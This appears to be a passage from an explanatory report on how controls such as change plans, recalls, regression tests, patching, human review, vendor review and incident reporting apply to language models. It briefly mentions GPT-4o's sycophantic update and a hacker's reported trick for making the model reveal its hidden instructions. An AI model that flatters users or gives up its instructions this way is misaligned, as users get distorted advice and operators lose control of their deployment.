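1. Once a year, the company retrains the model on scans from newer machines.
2. It tests the new version on 2,000 scans that it never uses for training. The new version must find at least 92% of the nodules and wrongly flag no more than 10% of healthy patients.
3. It also checks the results separately for each type of scanner, because a better average could hide a decline on one of them.
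4. If the new version passes every test, the company releases it and updates the instructions for doctors. If not, hospitals keep the old version.

If the company wanted the model to find broken ribs as well, that change would be outside the plan, and the company would probably have to apply again. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance covers when a change still requires a new application.

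The plan is a good replacement for approving each change, because the company has to set the pass mark before it sees the results. OpenAI had no such rule for deciding what to do when its testers and users disagreed. But a plan works only if the manufacturer can foresee the changes and decide when they happen. A company that builds a medical chatbot on a rented language model may be able to do neither, since the vendor can update the model for reasons unrelated to medicine.

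The FDA's guidance on change plans has been final since August 2025, but its broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life has been a draft since January 2025. The agency made finishing that draft a priority for fiscal year 2027, along with drafting guidance on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

The rules for generative models are at an earlier stage. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use them (FDA, 2026). Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists what the agency thinks may set these devices apart: people can type anything, similar prompts can produce different outputs, and updates to the underlying model can change the device. The discussion paper asks 26 questions and isn't guidance, even in draft, according to Lenz's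 *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026). By November the agency had received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. There is little experience to draw on, because as of September no device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive.

One proposal in the paper is a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on how doctors train. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* describes two stages, benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. The second stage will probably matter more, because the Oxford trial found that a chatbot's exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with its help.

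### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

If testing before release misses a fault, the manufacturer can recall the device. A recall doesn't always mean sending the device back, since the manufacturer may be able to correct the software where it is.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* examined 903 AI devices and found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%). Half of these recalls came within 1.2 years of FDA authorization. Only 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported study of how they performed in clinical use.

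For comparison, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* cites research that found a publicly reported clinical study for about half of all AI devices. If that share applies to the 903 devices, manufacturers recalled 13 of the roughly 450 with a study (2.9%) and 30 of the roughly 450 without one (6.6%), more than twice the rate.

Other research supports this. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* matched the FDA's list of AI devices with its recall database in November 2024. According to the summary in *PROACTIVE-AI*, which describes a tool for predicting recalls, devices without reported clinical validation had more recalls each, and larger ones. The number of patients in clinical trials was the most influential factor in the tool's model. Both analyses used the same dataset, so their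 agreement adds less evidence than a study of different devices would, although *PROACTIVE-AI* presents it as support from two independent methods.

These studies don't prove that more testing would have prevented the recalls. Devices made by publicly traded companies were also more likely to be recalled, perhaps because large companies sell more devices and hear about more faults. Some recalls were for physical hazards unrelated to a model's accuracy. Still, most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, which doesn't require manufacturers to test them on patients first. If many faults appear within about a year, hospitals have good reason to watch a new device more closely during that year.

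A low rate of product recalls is not evidence that the medical devices still on the market work well, because a model's poor performance can be hard to notice. A nurse notices when an infusion pump stops. But if a model misses one tumour in ten when its maker promised one in twenty, each doctor sees only a few of the missed cases, often months later, and may reasonably blame bad luck.

### Tests that need the same output twice

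After changing a program, developers normally do regression testing, which means they rerun their old tests and compare the outputs with saved ones. If an output differs, they assume the change caused it. That assumption is sound only if the old version would have given the same output again.

Language models often don't produce the same text when given the same prompt. A model gives each possible next token a probability and then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

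Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested whether a model set to zero temperature gives the same answer every time. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's place of birth, with 992 continuing "Queens, New York" and 8 continuing "New York City".

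The cause is a combination of rounding and how busy the server is:

1. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 again gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.
2. To save time, a server processes several people's requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how many people are using the server at that moment.
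3. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, because the fastest method for a small batch is not the fastest for a large one. The model's probabilities therefore change very slightly.
4. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can reverse their order. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the answer may be different too.

If the server gets exactly the same batch again, it produces the same results. But a customer can't control who else is using the server, so the results seem to the customer to vary at random. Many engineers had blamed the chips' parallel processors, which may finish their work in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines found that this isn't the main reason.

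The researchers then rewrote the key calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten calculations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 seconds after some improvements.

Without this fix, a test that compares exact text is useless for long answers. If the developers had saved the most common answer about Feynman, an unchanged model would have failed the test about 92% of the time. Both birthplaces are correct, so the test would have flagged a harmless difference. The fix solves only part of the problem, because retraining a model changes the wording of many answers even on a repeatable server. It mainly helps engineers investigate faults, because they can reproduce the answer that a customer complained about.

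Developers can instead check whether each answer has the right properties, such as the correct deadline, and compare how often the two versions fail. One test case may be enough to reveal a fault in conventional software, but a bank needs about 2,300 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%. If a program can check the deadline, grading thousands of answers takes little effort, but employees spending two minutes on each answer would need about 150 hours to grade both sets.

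### Why a fault in the weights is hard to patch

When a conventional program displays the wrong deadline, a programmer can find the line responsible, change 20 days to 30, and leave the rest of the program unchanged. A language model has no such line because its answer comes from weights that it also uses for other answers, so correcting one answer can cause an error in another.

Training a model to correct one answer can make another wrong. For example, a toy model might have two weights, 20 and 40. Its output for a personal account is the first weight, and its output for a joint account is the sum of both. It gives 60 days for joint accounts, which is right, but 20 days for personal accounts, which should be 30. Training only on the correct answer for personal accounts raises the first weight to 30, which fixes that answer but raises the one for joint accounts to 70 days. If the developer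 trains on both kinds of account, the first weight rises to 30 and the second falls to 30, so both answers are right.

In a model with two weights, anyone can see what else a correction will affect, but in a model with billions, the developer has to guess which other answers might change and test them. The research on neurons described earlier suggests that this is hard to avoid, since making a model get a single fact wrong usually required changing many neurons.

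A developer therefore has four main options, none of which is quite a patch:

- Change the written instructions. This takes minutes and affects every conversation, but the model may not follow them reliably.
- Check or correct the output with separate software. This works well for a deadline, but there is no equally simple check for flattery.
- Retrain the model. This can correct the behaviour itself, but it takes longer, and the developer has to repeat the tests because other behaviour may have changed.
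- Go back to the previous version. This removes the new fault along with any improvements, and it restores the old version's faults.

OpenAI used the first option on Sunday night and the last on Monday. Going back to an earlier version works as well for a language model as for ordinary software if the developer has kept that version and runs the model on its own servers. It doesn't work for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

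The Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 lists similar remedies for the models it covers: adjusting the model's output (an overlay), recalibrating the model, or redeveloping it. Bankers are used to not always being able to fix a model directly. Security teams may find this harder to accept because they expect to fix a known flaw once. For a language model, they should record a fault as reduced rather than removed, and keep testing for it.

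### Human review

Organisations often rely on an employee to check a model's output before anyone uses it. This assumes that the employee judges the output independently and will reject it if it is bad. Errors in older software were often obvious, such as a blank page or a negative age, but a language model's errors are usually fluent and plausible.

In the randomised experiment on automation bias described earlier, people were more likely to let a wrong suggestion stand when correcting it took extra effort. This is a problem for any bank whose software lets employees approve a letter with one click but makes them fill in a form to reject it.

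The Oxford trial suggests that people can be poor at filtering chatbots' suggestions. If people took all their answers from those suggestions, they raised the share of correct conditions only from 34.0% to 38.7%. The odds of a condition being correct rose from 0.34 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.52 to 0.387 ÷ 0.613 ≈ 0.63, which means people were only about 1.2 times as likely to keep a correct suggestion as a wrong one.

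The participants were members of the public with no medical training. A bank employee who can check the fee policy would probably do better, but the radiologists in the study mentioned earlier gained nothing from AI despite their expertise, so employers need to measure how well their own reviewers do.

Employees could instead decide before they see the model's recommendation. In the earlier example of 10,000 complaints a month, the model got 400 wrong and employees caught 70% of the errors, which left 120. Suppose instead that an employee decides each case alone and gets 5% wrong, with errors independent of the model's. The employee and the model are then both wrong in 10,000 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 20 cases, and they disagree in 860. If a second employee settles the disagreements and also gets 5% wrong, that adds 43 errors, for a total of 63.

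This halves the errors, but the model saves the bank almost no work because employees still have to decide every case. The benefit would also disappear if the second employee got about 12% of the disputed cases wrong, which is possible because those cases are likely to be the hard ones. The bank might reasonably use this method for account closures and for a small random sample of refunds. The sample would also show how often the model and its usual reviewers are wrong.

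### What a buyer can't inspect

Most organisations rent their language models, and they review the vendor first, much as they would for any other software. Buyers of ordinary software rarely see the source code either, but they usually get a numbered version that stays the same until they install the next one, so they can test it once and rely on the result for a while.

A company that rents a language model usually can't inspect the training data, so it can't tell whether its own test questions were in there. It also can't see the weights, or every instruction and filter the vendor has added. It may not know which other models the vendor used in training, although these could explain why two products make the same mistakes. It can't always tell when the model has changed, either. OpenAI didn't announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later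 admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. Some of the public detail about the changed instructions came from a hacker who said on X that he had tricked the model into revealing them, as Fortune reported.

US bank supervisors acknowledge in SR 26-2 that vendors may withhold code, data or methods. They still consider it sound practice for a bank to understand a vendor's model, including its design and the data behind it, and to monitor its results. The guidance doesn't cover generative models. A bank that applied it to a vendor's generative model anyway could monitor the results, but couldn't do much of what the guidance recommends for understanding the model's design and data.

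The FDA has suggested that a model's developer could give confidential information directly to the agency in a "master file", without showing it to the device maker. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still be responsible for showing independently that its product was safe and effective.

A buyer can make up for some of this by testing the model continually. Suppose a bank sends a rented model 200 new test cases every night and knows that the model normally fails about four of them (2%). If the bank investigates whenever there are ten or more failures, it will get a false alarm about once every four and a half months. If an unannounced update raises the failure rate to 6%, the bank will get an alarm on about three nights in four. A rise from 2% to 3% would take much longer to detect, so the bank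 should also add up the results over several weeks.

The bank should ask for a contract that lets it stay on a fixed version, requires notice of changes, and allows enough time to test a new version before the vendor retires the old one. A small customer may not get these terms, but it can still avoid using the model for decisions where an unnoticed change would do serious harm.

### Reporting incidents

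Organisations record incidents so they can respond quickly and avoid repeating them. In computing, most of this practice comes from cybersecurity. NIST's main guide to incident response, SP 800-61, dates from 2004, and *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) points out that even the 2025 edition is for cybersecurity incidents. When someone breaks into a system, the victim is usually its owner, who can see what happened in the logs. If a chatbot gives someone bad advice, the system is working normally, its logs contain an ordinary conversation, and the person may never find out that the advice was wrong.

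NIST held a workshop on the problem in May 2026, with more than 400 participants, and published the findings on 2 November as Internal Report (IR) 8621. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. It identifies several areas for further work:

- updating SP 800-61, and perhaps producing new material to help model developers prepare for incidents
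- monitoring systems and collecting evidence
- sharing information about incidents
- clarifying what developers, the organisations that deploy their models, and users are each responsible for

IR 8621 is therefore mainly an account of what is missing, and organisations can't yet use it as a procedure.

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), the slides that opened the workshop, proposes two categories of incident: attacks on an AI system, and harm caused by the system's use or failure. The second includes hallucinations and sycophancy, so the GPT-4o update would count even though nobody attacked the system. But NIST planned to concentrate its advice for this category on harm to national security and public safety, so a thousand letters with the wrong appeal deadline would probably fall outside that focus.

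Even when somebody reports an incident, the cause can be hard to establish. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) gives three reasons: failures depend heavily on where and how people use a system; faults can enter at many points, such as when a developer retrains the model; and causes are hard to infer from behaviour. An investigator should therefore have the prompt, the full output, the model's version, its instructions and the time. If the vendor has already replaced the model, the investigator may be unable to reproduce the failure.

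Reports are most useful when organisations pool them. Suppose a medical model makes a certain dangerous error once in 100,000 answers, and each of 300 hospitals gets 5,000 answers a month from it. A single hospital would see the error about once every 20 months and might dismiss it as a one-off. Together, the hospitals would see 15 cases a month. Pooling is difficult now because reports are scattered across so many separate collections. A workshop presentation published by NIST counted about 23 organisations involved in incident reporting, as well as others that track software vulnerabilities or data breaches. A planned standard, ISO/IEC 25870, would at least define what information a report should contain. Its developers have compared existing schemes for security flaws, medical devices and consumer products, according to slides published by NIST.

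*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident to include events that could have caused harm but didn't. Aviation also collects such near misses, and a bank could easily record them. In the 10,000-complaint example, employees catch 280 of the model's errors each month and miss 120. The bank may never hear about the 120, but it can study the 280 immediately to see what the model gets wrong, bearing in mind that these are the errors employees find easiest to spot.

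### Which controls carry over

Controls outside the companies that build or use AI can also need changes. For example, firms that make DNA to order had to update how they screen orders because of AI-designed proteins. The table sorts the controls by how well they work for a language model that takes no action itself.

| Control | Verdict | Reason or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Returning to the previous version | Carries over | Works if the developer runs the model and kept the old version, but not for downloaded copies |
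| Limits and checks in separate software | Carries over | They don't depend on how the model works, but somebody must be able to state the rule |
| Product recalls | Carry over | Still useful, but users may not notice that a model has become less accurate |
| Change approval | Needs changing | Test the combined change, and let expert doubts delay a release |
| Plans for future changes | Need changing | Suit a model with a defined task, but not yet one that a vendor updates at will |
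| Human review | Needs changing | Measure how many errors reviewers catch, and make rejecting as easy as approving |
| Vendor review | Needs changing | Test continually, and negotiate fixed versions and notice of changes |
| Incident reporting | Needs changing | Include harm without a break-in, record near misses, and pool reports |
| Regression tests that compare exact text | Fail for long answers | Compare failure rates over many answers |
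| Patching one fault and leaving everything else unchanged | Fails | Retrain and retest, or control the output from outside |
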